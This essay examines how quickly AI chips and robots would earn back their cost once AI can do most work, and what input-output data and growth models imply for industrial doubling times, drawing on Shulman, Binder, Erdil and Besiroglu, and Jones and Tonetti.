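# Payback time of AI chips and robots once AI can do most work

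## How long a chip or robot would take to earn its price

In June 2023, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, Carl Shulman argued that once AI could do human work, an AI chip would earn back its price in weeks and a robot in months. He thought an industrial system made of such machines, including its factories and power plants, could eventually be doubling in size in under a year. Shulman is an independent researcher with a background in philosophy and law, and was then an adviser to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He discussed the subject again in 2024 in 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that the world economy now takes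 about 15 years to double.

The argument assumes full automation, meaning that AI and robots can do every task that production needs, including making more chips and robots. It does not assume that such machines will exist soon. Today an extra factory adds little if nobody is free to work in it, and the human population grows by only about 1% a year. If AI and robots can do every task, the industry that builds the factory can also build its workers.

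Shulman expected robots to arrive gradually. Manufacturers make only hundreds of thousands of industrial robots a year, so he thought people would do the physical work at first, with an AI that understood the whole job directing them through a phone and headset. Meanwhile, the car industry, which builds over 60 million vehicles a year, would convert to making robots. Producing the same weight of machinery would yield about a billion human-sized robots a year. Once there are about as many robots as people, the important measure is how long the whole collection of chips, robots and factories takes to build another like itself. Shulman used the payback calculations as a first way to estimate that time.

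### The sum

Payback time is how long a machine must work before the value of its output, less running costs, equals what it cost. Doubling time is how long a stock of machines, or an economy's output, takes to become twice as large. The formula for payback is short:

payback time in years = purchase cost ÷ (hourly wage replaced × hours worked per year × relative productivity − yearly running costs)

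Relative productivity is the machine's hourly output divided by the hourly output of the worker whose wage is used in the formula. If one worker's job takes several chips, the purchase cost includes all of them.

Under certain conditions, a machine's payback time is close to the time its owner needs to double the stock of machines. An owner who saves a machine's earnings until they cover the price of a second machine doubles the stock in exactly one payback time, while an owner who could reinvest continuously in small amounts would take about 0.69 of a payback time (the natural logarithm of 2). Both results assume that the owner spends all the earnings on new machines, and that the price of machines and the wage they replace stay constant as the machines multiply.

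In 2023 Shulman estimated that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI, would earn back its price in a few weeks if it cost "tens of thousands of dollars" and did skilled work worth $100 an hour. In 2024 he used the example of Nvidia's H100 AI chip, which cost about $30,000. At $100 an hour, it would earn that back in 300 hours, or 12.5 days of continuous work.

Electricity hardly changes the payback time. Damon Binder's 2026 studies estimate how fast an automated economy could grow, using input-output tables (official statistics of what each industry buys from every other). He puts an eight-chip server's power draw at about 12 kilowatts, which at ten cents a kilowatt-hour costs 15 cents per chip per hour. The building around the chip costs more. With its share of cooling, power supply and networking, Binder's server costs $425,000, or $53,000 a chip, which raises Shulman's payback time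 from 12.5 days to 22.

The payback time depends heavily on how many hours the chip works. At forty hours a week, the same chip would bring in $4,000 a week and take seven and a half weeks to cover $30,000. Shulman counts all 168 hours in the week because software does not sleep, take holidays, or spend decades in school and retirement. Over a full year, 8,760 hours at $100 an hour come to $876,000.

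The wage Shulman assumes also looks generous. He uses a top professional's pay, $100 an hour, because software can be copied perfectly, so once developers have one model as good as the best engineers, every suitable chip can run it. He notes that millions of Americans earn more than that, and a few earn over $1,000 an hour. But he also put mean world income at around $10,000 a year, or about $5 an hour, and at that wage the chip would need 250 days to earn its price. The $100 figure seems fair for the first chips, since their owners would put them to the best-paid work, but it is a poor guide to what the hundred-millionth chip would earn.

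Shulman based his estimate for robots on a factory worker earning $50,000 a year. A robot as skilled as a very good worker, running around the clock, might produce "a few hundred thousand dollars" of value a year. If it cost $50,000, it would pay for itself in three months at $200,000 a year, or two months at $300,000. In 2024 he gave a more cautious estimate, that industrial robots costing $50,000 to $100,000 and each replacing several workers would pay for themselves in "well under a year" after the improvements he expects from mass production and better control software.

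The robot estimate is less certain than the chip estimate. Buyers could get an H100 in 2024 at a known price. The $50,000 in the robot estimate is what a good industrial robot cost, but nobody was selling one that could do everything a factory worker does. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that hands are the scarce and expensive part, and that manufacturers make few of them partly because nobody has the software to use them well. So his price is a forecast for a product that companies would make as a result of full automation.

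### Later versions

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar have since repeated the robot calculation in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a Forethought research note. A footnote in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a version that also includes the costs of power, computing and wear. Binder did the calculation for a robot and for a server.

| Estimate | Machine and price | Value of a year's work | Payback |
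|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Humanoid robot, $100,000 | $240,000: a $40,000 wage, times 3 for working day and night, times 2 for skill | 5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Humanoid robot, $100,000 | $225,000: a $50,000 salary, times 5 for longer hours, less $25,000 running costs | Under 6 months |
| Binder | Humanoid robot, $30,000 | About $260,000: $30 an hour for 8,760 hours | 6 weeks |
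| Binder | Eight-chip server and its data centre, $425,000 | The pay of about 130 workers | About a week |

Before running costs, the three estimates of a robot's yearly output are within 10% of each other, so nearly all the spread in payback time comes from the robot's price. Binder's price assumes mass production; at $100,000, his robot would also take about four and a half months to earn its price. The estimates are not independent, because Davidson's earlier modelling of AI progress grew out of Shulman's work and all the estimates use the same formula with similar inputs. Their agreement therefore mostly shows that the multiplication was done correctly.

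The multipliers for skill and hours are more doubtful than the wages. Davidson and Hadshar's payback time of five months rises to ten without the doubling for skill, and to two and a half years without the night work as well, which would make the robot a decent investment but not a revolutionary one. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that longer hours bring diminishing returns in some manual jobs (a robot waiter would not earn $30 an hour at four in the morning), though they expect a robot's focus and ready-made training to compensate. The multiplier for hours looks sound for factories, where work can run through the night, but is probably too high for the whole economy. Davidson and Hadshar call their own five-month figure too simplistic, chiefly because a fast-growing robot industry would have to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones, and they end up nearer a year.

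But MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that at returns of 200% a year, outside investors would rush to buy robots, so the number of robots could at first grow faster than their own earnings could fund. The limit would then be how quickly manufacturers can build them.

Binder's wage assumption for the server is not obvious. He divides the server's speed by an estimate of the human brain's and adjusts for people working only about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, which gives roughly 130 workers per server. At the $30 an hour he uses for robots, 130 workers cost $7.8 million a year, so the server repays its $425,000 price in about 20 days. At the $70,000 a year he uses elsewhere in the study, it takes 17 days. A payback time of one week requires a wage of about $85 an hour, close to Shulman's wage for skilled professionals. A two- or threefold difference in the wage matters little here, because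 the number of workers per server is far less certain than their pay.

### How many chips make a worker

Shulman gets 12.5 days by assuming that one H100 does the work of one person. He thinks the chip is close to a human brain in operations per second but acknowledges that it has less memory. His solution is to pool chips. A thousand together can hold a very large model and run it thousands of times as often as a brain would, serving many jobs at once. The average cost per worker stays the same, but only while there are enough jobs to keep the cluster busy. The smallest purchase rises from one chip for $30,000 to a thousand for $30 million.

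The comparison of speeds is much less certain. The usual reference is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), for which he consulted more than 30 experts. His preferred method, summarized in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), counts signals between brain cells. The brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 connections, and each cell fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times a second, so about 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive every second. If modeling the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 basic arithmetic operations, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second (FLOP/s).

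That range spans four orders of magnitude. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, which is roughly the speed of one H100, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He also warns that these numbers alone don't determine which computers would match a person, because memory and the speed of moving data also limit performance.

Before electricity, payback time is proportional to the number of chips needed to do one worker's job. If it takes 10 chips, the hardware costs $300,000 and pays for itself in 125 days at $100 an hour. If it takes 100 chips, payback takes 3.4 years, or about four after subtracting $15 an hour for electricity. Somewhere past 650 chips per worker, electricity costs the full $100 an hour, and the hardware never pays for itself. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, one chip does the work of a hundred people and repays its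 price in three hours.

The same uncertainty applies to robots, because they need chips to control them. Shulman's $50,000 robot, which produces $250,000 a year, would pay for itself in about two and a half months if the chips are left out. Adding one H100 raises that to just under four months, and adding ten raises it to 17. Controlling a body may well take much less computing than a whole brain does, and Shulman expects small models to handle easy tasks, but a payback of a few months depends on robots needing few chips.

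Evidence from working systems narrows the range a little. In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on the tasks AI could already do. It estimated that the company's hardware for running models was equivalent to about 480,000 H100s and produced about 19 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). It compared this output with the number of tokens a person thinks through in an eight-hour day, and with the number OpenAI's model GPT-5 used on software tasks that take people a known amount of time. The median estimate was 7 million workers, or about 15 per H100, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million, or about 0.8 to 600 per H100. At $100 an hour per worker, 15 workers on eight-hour days would repay the price of an H100 in two and a half days, and 0.8 of a worker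 would repay it in about a month and a half.

Counting brains gives a longer payback time for the same machines, 52 days. By Epoch AI's figures, they perform about 10^25 operations a day, because chips in service run well below their top speed. At 10^15 operations per second for each brain, that equals about 116,000 brains working around the clock, or about four chips per brain. Epoch AI says its two counts differ by a factor of 500, but its own numbers give about 60. For anyone who uses the brain as the yardstick, 52 days looks like a better central figure than 12.5 days.

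The token count covers only work that AI could already do, and the rest may cost more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used test results from METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For several models, he divided the AI's cost of doing a task by the time the task takes a person. At their cheapest, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 per human hour, compared with $120 for a software engineer. They cost far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 went from $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3, an older OpenAI model, reached $350 an hour.

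Ord suspects that the prices assumed for the OpenAI models were several times too high. His method probably overstates costs further, because it divides the full budget allowed per task by the length of a typical task, even though many successful runs cost much less than the budget. The dollar figures are also for 2025 models. Even after these corrections, the computing needed per worker may rise as an agent nears the limit of its abilities.

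METR (2026) has since proposed a measure that fits this pattern. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget above which people become more cost-effective than AI agents. Its worked example is a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where each further 1% of improvement costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. As long as such a budget exists, people are still more cost-effective for larger jobs and full automation has not arrived, no matter how quickly a chip earns back its price on smaller ones.

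Even if AI can do most work and each AI worker needs only a chip or two, the time a chip takes to earn its price may differ from the time machines need to make the goods that went into making them. Shulman wanted to estimate the second and was using prices as "a start". When he finished his robot calculation in 2023, Patel remarked that it gave the financial return. Shulman agreed, and said that the financial and physical returns would diverge. The $30,000 price of an H100 included a large markup, because buyers were competing for a short supply, and a share of the design cost, which does not recur with each copy. Both make the chip look harder to reproduce than it is. The price also included only a small share of the cost of the factory, which its owner expects to run for years, and this makes the chip look easier to reproduce.

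## From payback to growth: what economic models say

How fast a whole economy grows depends on physical payback, the time machines take to replace what went into them, including their share of factories and energy. Financial payback, measured at market prices and wages, can be much shorter. A chip may earn back its price in 12.5 days, but the world's stock of chips can double in that time only if factories can make enough of them.

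*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses a standard formula that shows how little extra machines add today without extra workers. Output equals technology × labour^0.7 × capital^0.3, so doubling capital (machines and buildings) without adding workers raises output by only 23% (2^0.3 is 1.23). The next doubling takes twice as much investment and again adds only 23%. Doubling the workers as well would double output. Rich countries have instead kept growing mainly by making each worker about 2% more productive every year.

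If machines can replace workers, this drag disappears. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models that they revised in 2025, describe a stock of machines that builds more of itself. Its growth rate is *sA − d*, where *s* is the reinvestment share (the part of output that goes into more productive capacity instead of consumption), *A* is the number of machines one machine can build in a year, and *d* is the share that wears out each year. A machine that builds *A* machines a year takes 1/*A* years to build one, so the same equation in terms of payback is:

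growth rate = reinvestment share ÷ physical payback time − depreciation

doubling time = 0.69 ÷ growth rate

Suppose physical payback takes one year and nothing wears out. If owners reinvest all output, the stock of machines doubles in about eight months. If they reinvest half, it takes about 17 months. Depreciation matters more when owners reinvest less. If a fifth of the machines wear out each year, the two doubling times become ten months and 28 months, and owners who reinvest only a fifth of output just replace the machines that wear out.

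Shulman's 12.5-day payback would give a doubling time of about nine days in this equation. Nobody defends that figure, and Shulman himself went on to correct it for the cost of the factories.

### Paying for a factory in one year

A company might amortise a factory, spreading its cost over ten years, and the equipment inside it over five. Shulman pointed out on the Dwarkesh Podcast that this doesn't work in an economy that doubles every year, because this year's production needs a whole new factory and most of the return has to come in the first year. He therefore multiplied capital costs by about ten.

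He expected savings large enough to offset the increase. Manufacturers would produce on a far larger scale, stop paying for human thinking, and apply expert supervision and new technology at every step. He thought this could cut costs tenfold or more, so that a $50,000 robot might need only $5,000 of inputs at today's prices. The faster write-off multiplies that by ten, which brings the cost back to $50,000, but the robot's yearly work is worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. He concluded that the stock of robots could double in less than a year, and later in months.

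The tenfold increase deserves more confidence than the tenfold saving, because the increase is almost simple arithmetic, at least for long-lived buildings, while the saving is a forecast. The best precedent Shulman gave 80,000 Hours for the saving is solar panels. Their price fell from about $1,800 a watt in the 1950s to about $1, but that took about 70 years.

For chips he used the accounts of Taiwan's TSMC, the world's leading chip manufacturer. In 2022 its revenue was about $70 billion, and it owned plant and equipment worth about $100 billion. If its customers had to pay for all that plant and equipment in one year on top of their usual bills, they would pay $170 billion, and prices would rise to about 2.4 times their usual level. An H100 whose price rose in proportion would cost $73,000, which it would earn back in 30 days at $100 an hour.

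But if chips repay their price in 30 days, their owners will want to expand much more often than once a year. TSMC would then have to recover the cost of its plant in even less time, and prices would rise again. The figures become consistent at a price of about $209,000 a chip and a payback time of 87 days, which gives a doubling time of two months. Counting TSMC's factories therefore makes the doubling time about seven times longer than the naive estimate of nine days, even if the chips still earn $100 an hour.

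This estimate could be too high or too low. TSMC receives only part of what buyers pay for an H100, so the chip's full price would rise by a smaller percentage than TSMC's price. But the calculation leaves out TSMC's suppliers, such as ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. They would also need new factories and would have to recover the cost just as fast. Balance sheets also list old factories and equipment at less than it would cost to rebuild them, and the calculation assumes that construction takes no time.

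### How cheap an AI worker has to be

Erdil and Besiroglu approach the problem from the other end and ask how cheap an AI worker must be for the economy to grow by 30% a year, the threshold for explosive growth. In their model, owners invest a share *s* of output, partly in AI workers and partly in other capital. Adding one AI worker, as productive as an average American, costs *c* dollars. They fit the technology term to the US economy of 2019, which had output of $20 trillion, capital of $70 trillion and 180 million workers. If owners choose the mix of investment that gives the fastest growth, and nothing wears out:

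growth rate ≈ 1,262 × *s* ÷ *c*^0.7

Growth of 30% a year then requires *c* to be at most $150,000 × *s*^(10/7). If people reinvest 20% of output, close to historical saving rates in Western countries, the limit is about $15,000. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that an AI worker would cost about the same, using Carlsmith's 10^15 operations per second for the brain and 2023 chip prices, so the condition is only just met.

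The formula already allows for labour losing value as AI workers multiply. With today's mix of workers and capital, one more worker in the model adds about $78,000 of output a year, so an AI worker costing $15,000 would pay for itself in 70 days. Once growth settles at its long-run rate, each worker has about $6,400 of other capital, compared with $390,000 for an American in 2019. An extra worker then adds about $23,000 a year, so payback takes eight months.

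The result is sensitive to the cost of an AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that an H100 does the work of about 1.6 brains in practice. At Binder's price of $53,000 for a chip and its share of the data centre, each worker costs $33,000, and the required reinvestment share rises from 20% to 35%. Depreciation of about 30% a year, which is plausible for chips that last three years, would double that share to about 70%. If the brain does 10^16 operations per second instead of 10^15, even the original estimate of the cost per worker rises to $150,000, and people would have to reinvest everything. The calculation also leaves out robots. Giving every AI worker a $100,000 body would raise the required share from 20% to 83%.

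Erdil and Besiroglu report that the cost of computing was halving about every two and a half years. At that pace, falling prices would cancel the corrections for data centres and depreciation in six or seven years. The model therefore strongly supports explosive growth some years after AI can do all work, but gives weaker support for it starting on the first day.

Construction delays matter more than Erdil and Besiroglu suggest. They test an average lag between spending money and having the finished plant, and conclude that it can "safely" be ignored. But in their equations, a lag of a little over three years cuts growth from 30% to about 19%, well below the threshold. The faster the economy would otherwise grow, the more a lag slows it. With a one-year payback and all output going into new machines, an average lag of three years lengthens the doubling time from eight months to 19 months.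 Chip factories now take years to build, so Shulman's doubling times depend on AI speeding up construction as well as doing the work inside the factories.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth keeps accelerating if doubling all machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60%, because better technology supplies the rest of the increase needed. The estimate of research productivity they use already allows for new ideas getting harder to find. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI capable of most or all work arrives.

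Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion from a wider range of models. Automating production is enough to raise growth sharply, even if people still do all the research. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. If machines do both, *A* rises too, and the stock of robots might double in one year and triple in the next.

They also consider natural resources, which nobody can manufacture. In a version of the model with a fixed supply of land, long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs investment cannot increase. Today those inputs are labour and land, which earn about two-thirds of income. After full automation, land would be the only one, earning perhaps 5%. If technology improved by 1% a year, growth would therefore rise from 1.5% to 20%. That would be the greatest acceleration in history, though still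 short of 30%. Growth could be faster for a time while machines were still scarce relative to land.

### Objections that survive full automation

Shulman's $100 wage cannot last once there are billions of AI workers. Arithmetic is a precedent. People were once paid to do sums by hand. Machines now do billions of times as many sums, but nobody pays billions of times as much for them. Shulman estimates that each doubling of the world's computing power has raised the computer industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects something similar for thinking in general, with the price of a lawyer's or doctor's time falling at least ten-thousandfold relative to the price of a piece of toast.

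He replies that arithmetic lost value because everything it was combined with stayed scarce. When a country's population doubles, and its buildings and tools catch up, output roughly doubles too, because people can do all the different jobs. He expects computing to behave more like population as AI becomes able to do more of those jobs. Wages would also take time to start falling, because ten million H100s a year, counting each as one human brain, would be a small addition to a world of 8 billion people.

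The reply works for physical payback but not for the 12.5-day financial payback, which applies only to the first buyers. A robot that can build another robot in a year can still do so after the price of its labour falls to a cent an hour, because the price of robots will have fallen too.

Another objection is that people might still want human nannies, therapists and athletes even if robots could do everything. As other goods became cheap, these services would take up a growing share of spending and hold back total growth. This is an example of the Baumol effect, in which sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending.

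How much this matters depends on the size of the human sector and on how readily people accept substitutes. Economists measure this readiness with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if people accept no substitutes and rises as they become more willing to switch. Erdil and Besiroglu find that even in a pessimistic case, where a quarter of tasks are reserved for people and the elasticity is one-third, automating the rest would make output eight times as large. If that took less than eight years, growth would average over 30% a year before slowing. If only 5% to 10% of tasks were reserved for people and the elasticity were 0.7, which they consider more realistic, output would grow a thousandfold or more.

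Shulman doubts that people would still prefer human workers once they compared them with robots. A robot nanny could be available day and night and draw on experience with millions of children. If incomes were fairly equal, parents who wanted a human nanny would have to work about an hour for each hour of care. This argument seems persuasive for many services, but not for sport or religion, where people are paying partly for a human to be involved.

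The objection also applies much more to consumption than to industry, because a robot factory doesn't need a human touch. Trammell and Korinek show that if only the production of machines is automated, the number of machines can keep growing rapidly even if a lack of human labour keeps consumption growing slowly. Measured GDP might therefore rise much more slowly than the number of robots and power plants, and Shulman's claim about doubling times is mainly about the robots and power plants.

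### Objections to the premise

The most detailed case for slow growth rests on tasks that machines cannot yet do. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats production as a chain of tasks, each done by people or machines, in which the scarcest task limits total output. The paper uses an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. At that value, if tasks that now make up a share *x* of costs could be done for free in unlimited amounts, total output would be multiplied by only 1 ÷ (1 − *x*).

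Examples from the January draft of Jones and Tonetti show how strong this limit is. Software is about 2% of the US economy, so automating it with infinite productivity adds about 2% to output. Automating all thinking work in the same way, which they put at a third of the economy, adds 50%. Spread over a decade, that would add about four percentage points to growth each year, which is a large boom but far from a yearly doubling. The 50% figure depends heavily on the elasticity, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

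They then simulate the future with a model fitted to US history since 1950. Automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth accelerates. In the March 2026 version, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060.

The explosion takes a long time to arrive because growth starts out slow. In the January draft, the strength of the feedback is 1.4, and any value above 1 eventually leads to an explosion. Starting from growth of 1.4% a year, a simplified version of the model takes 1 ÷ (0.4 × 0.014), or about 178 years, to reach it.

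Some of the measurements behind these dates are weak. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, a step they call "heroic". Their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people fell from at least 5 percentage points a year in January to at least 3 in March. But the general lesson does not depend on exact figures. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth will not speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these limiting tasks. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise concludes that AI's effect on total growth could look modest for a couple of decades.

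This is all consistent with Shulman's conditional claim. When machines can do every task in Jones and Tonetti's model, output becomes proportional to capital and growth explodes, as in Trammell and Korinek's. The dispute is about how long the last tasks will take to automate. Even if people always had to do 5% of tasks, unlimited automation of the rest would make output 20 times as large at an elasticity of 0.5. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining tasks, about 0.5% a year in the January draft.

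Critics have focused on the speed of automation. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that the model has no digital workers whose numbers grow with investment, although AI is starting to play that role in software engineering. The model also spreads new ideas across all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the bottlenecks. Both changes would speed up growth, but Coey admits that they are much easier to propose than to model. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth reaches 13% by 2040 in the fastest of Jones's scenarios, and predicts at least 30%, arguing that automation will come sooner.

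Lower forecasts also depend on limited automation. Jones and Tonetti cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade, and a reply by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel that raises this to 0.7. Both estimates start from the tasks AI can take over within those ten years. They are evidence against full automation arriving soon, but provide little evidence about how fast an economy would grow afterwards.

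Shulman told 80,000 Hours that several economists who at first rejected explosive growth were assuming that AI would fail at some human jobs, such as management or marketing, while others assumed that capable robots would never exist. He accepts that without robots growth would eventually stall, once every available person was doing physical work under AI direction. He thinks a sceptic who accepts that AI and robots could do all human jobs should argue about physical payback time instead. If robot and solar panel manufacturing were already close to its limits, the industrial base might take two to four years to double instead of less than one. Growth theory cannot rule that out, because payback time is one of its assumptions.

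## What industrial production data say about doubling times

National statistics on what industries own and produce make it possible to estimate physical payback instead of assuming it. Davidson and Hadshar make the simplest such estimate in their Forethought note. In 2022, US manufacturers used $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment to add $2.6 trillion of value to the materials they bought. (The note gives both figures in billions, which must be a slip, since US private industry as a whole owns about $27 trillion of plant and equipment.) At that rate, manufacturers take about two years to add as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth.

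Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to about a year. They expect running factories day and night to offset the cost of robot labour, and AI management to cut the time by a factor of two to four. The effect of AI management is a guess. The ratio is also crude, because it treats a dollar of breakfast cereal the same as a dollar of machine tools and leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on.

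Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), the first of a four-part series, covers the whole supply chain. Binder trained as a physicist and works at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He and Constantin Arnscheidt suggested the simple ratio to Davidson and Hadshar, so the two estimates are not fully independent, but Binder's uses far more data.

### The growth rate of a whole supply chain

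To illustrate the method, suppose an economy makes only machines and steel. A machine in a workshop can build two machines a year, each containing 10 tonnes of steel, and a machine in a steel mill can make 20 tonnes a year. Each new machine therefore takes six months of a machine's time in the workshop and another six months in the mill, so physical payback is one year. Counting only the workshop would give six months.

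An owner of 100 machines would do best to put 50 in the workshop and 50 in the mill. Together they would produce 100 new machines a year with no steel left over. If the new machines go straight to work and never wear out, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and doubles in about eight months. This is the toy economy's von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which it can expand with given production methods if all output is reinvested. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate it for any number of industries. Even if the workshop built machines instantly, the mill would limit growth to 200% a year.

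Binder applies the same reasoning to about 400 US industries, using data for 2017:

1. Input-output tables give the recipe for each product, such as how much electricity, ore and machining go into a dollar of aluminium.
2. Capital statistics give the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power plants, which raises the total from $27 trillion to $34 trillion.
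3. Equipment typically loses 10–20% of its value a year and buildings 2–4%, so part of output has to replace them.
4. Robots and computing take the place of labour, at the costs Binder uses in his payback estimates.
5. Census surveys show how much more each plant could make if it ran longer. Binder's main case is "emergency" utilisation, with factories staffed around the clock as in wartime but still stopping for maintenance.

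For every product, the following must then hold:

output = amount used up in production + amount replacing worn-out capital + growth rate × amount in use as capital

Binder finds the highest growth rate at which some mix of industries satisfies all these equations at once. It is 0.788 a year, so output doubles in about ten and a half months. Doubling would take 1.2 years if factories kept their present hours, and six and a half months if they never stopped.

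Results are similar in other rich countries. With free labour and present working hours, the doubling time ranges from 1.0 years in France to 1.8 in Germany. This range excludes Britain and Ireland, whose data Binder considers unreliable. He found no reliable figures for China.

### What slows it down

Binder also tests how far less favourable conditions would slow growth. All the cases below assume emergency utilisation.

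| Case | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much | 0.46 | 18 months |
| Buildings enter service after an average lag of two years | 0.49 | 17 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times the capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four-hour batteries replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |
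| Mining capital doubles, with lags of six months for buildings and one for equipment | 0.59 | 14 months |
| The same, with people consuming part of output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The number of chips needed to replace a worker largely determined the payback time of a single chip, but it matters much less for the doubling time. In the central case, robots and data centres are about 2% of output, because most of the effort goes into buildings, machinery and metals. If they cost ten times as much, the doubling time would therefore increase by less than a factor of two. Binder accepts, though, that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth a lot.

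Construction lags are shorter than construction times because materials arrive throughout the project and wait, on average, for about half of it. Most factories take one to two years to build, so a typical lag today is six months to a year. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could make such speeds normal. His conclusion holds even without faster construction, since a two-year lag still leaves the doubling time under a year and a half.

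Binder estimates that poorer metal ores would lower growth by only about 0.02 a year over the first several doublings. The copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and each halving of the grade doubles the rock that must be processed per tonne of copper. In an economy ten times as large, a tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much mining capital. But mining is a small part of the supply chain, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring.

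Oil is scarcer. People have already extracted about half of what is recoverable, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Replacing fossil fuels with solar power and batteries at 2023 costs would lengthen the doubling time to about 22 months. That estimate may be too short because it is based on four hours of storage, which cannot supply power through the night. Binder agreed when a commenter raised this objection.

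Consumption could slow growth by as much as any of these. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. He thinks competition would push the reinvestment share higher, since after two years a country that reinvested everything would produce twice as much as a rival that started out equal but reinvested half. There is also plenty of unmet demand, as giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Beyond that level, the case for reinvesting most output depends more on rivalry between countries and companies.

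These growth rates measure physical output, not GDP. As machines made goods abundant, the prices of those goods would collapse, and measured GDP growth could be fast or slow for the same output, depending on which prices statisticians used. A result of 0.79 therefore doesn't show that GDP growth would pass the 30% threshold for explosive growth.

The calculation assumes full automation only in manufacturing, construction, mining and energy. Whether machines can also replace doctors or babysitters makes almost no difference to the result. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show such an explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". That seems right, because production statistics from 2017 contain no information about when robots will be able to do the work.

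### Why the first doubling takes years

The central estimate is for an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth. Construction, machinery and metals make up half of that economy's output, compared with about 7% of US output today. Machinery's share alone would have to rise from 1% of output to 17%.

In the toy economy, suppose only 10 of the 100 machines start in the steel mill. They can make enough steel for only 20 new machines a year, so most of the workshop stands idle. If every new machine goes to the mill until the mill and workshop are in balance, the first doubling takes 14 months instead of eight, and later doublings take eight.

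Binder models this transition in the second part of his series, using 71 broader industries and holding consumption at today's level so that living standards do not fall. In his model, machinery and metals output doubles within months. Utilities, mainly electricity, are the slowest of the important industries to double, because they are already large and need a lot of capital. Binder treats utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size, since everything needs energy. Utility output takes 2.4 years to double if new capacity starts operating immediately, and about four years with average lags of four to six months. The next doubling takes about two years.

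Tearing down buildings and machines that the new economy doesn't need would save a few months at most, because most of them are still in use and much of the surplus is housing, which doesn't help much in building factories. With a reinvestment share of 30% and a one-year lag, the first doubling takes 6.7 years.

The model assumes that investors move money as efficiently as a single planner would, and that automated factories work well from the start. Both assumptions probably make the transition look faster than it would be. But companies may already have built many robots and power plants by the time AI can do all the work, which would speed it up. Four years seems a reasonable central estimate, which means robot owners could earn back their money several times before the economy doubled.

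### Faster ways to produce

American firms chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and interest rates were low. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and interest rates would be high, because capital would be so productive that tying it up for years would be very costly. Building a machine to last 30 years would make little sense if the economy doubled every year, because output would be a billion times larger by the time the machine wore out.

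In the third part of the series, Binder therefore assumes different production methods but no new technology. He is most confident about removing offices, personnel departments and everything else that factories have only because people work there. Combined with construction as fast as the best modern projects, this gives a growth rate of 0.88 a year, or a doubling time of nine and a half months. He then also assumes that average plants partly catch up with the best ones, that factories use cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and that more labour replaces some of the equipment.

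Binder also calculates that the maximum growth rate of US industry has more than halved since 1947, because firms kept replacing workers with machinery. A steel mill that used many workers and little equipment became too expensive when wages rose, but it could be the better choice again with robot workers. For products that have changed little, he lets the model choose methods from five years between 1947 and 2017. Together with most of the other changes, this raises growth to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. His overall estimate is a doubling time of four to eight months.

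The upper end of that range is easier to defend because the four-month figure depends on estimates of how flimsy machines can be and on combining factories from different decades in ways that nobody has tried.

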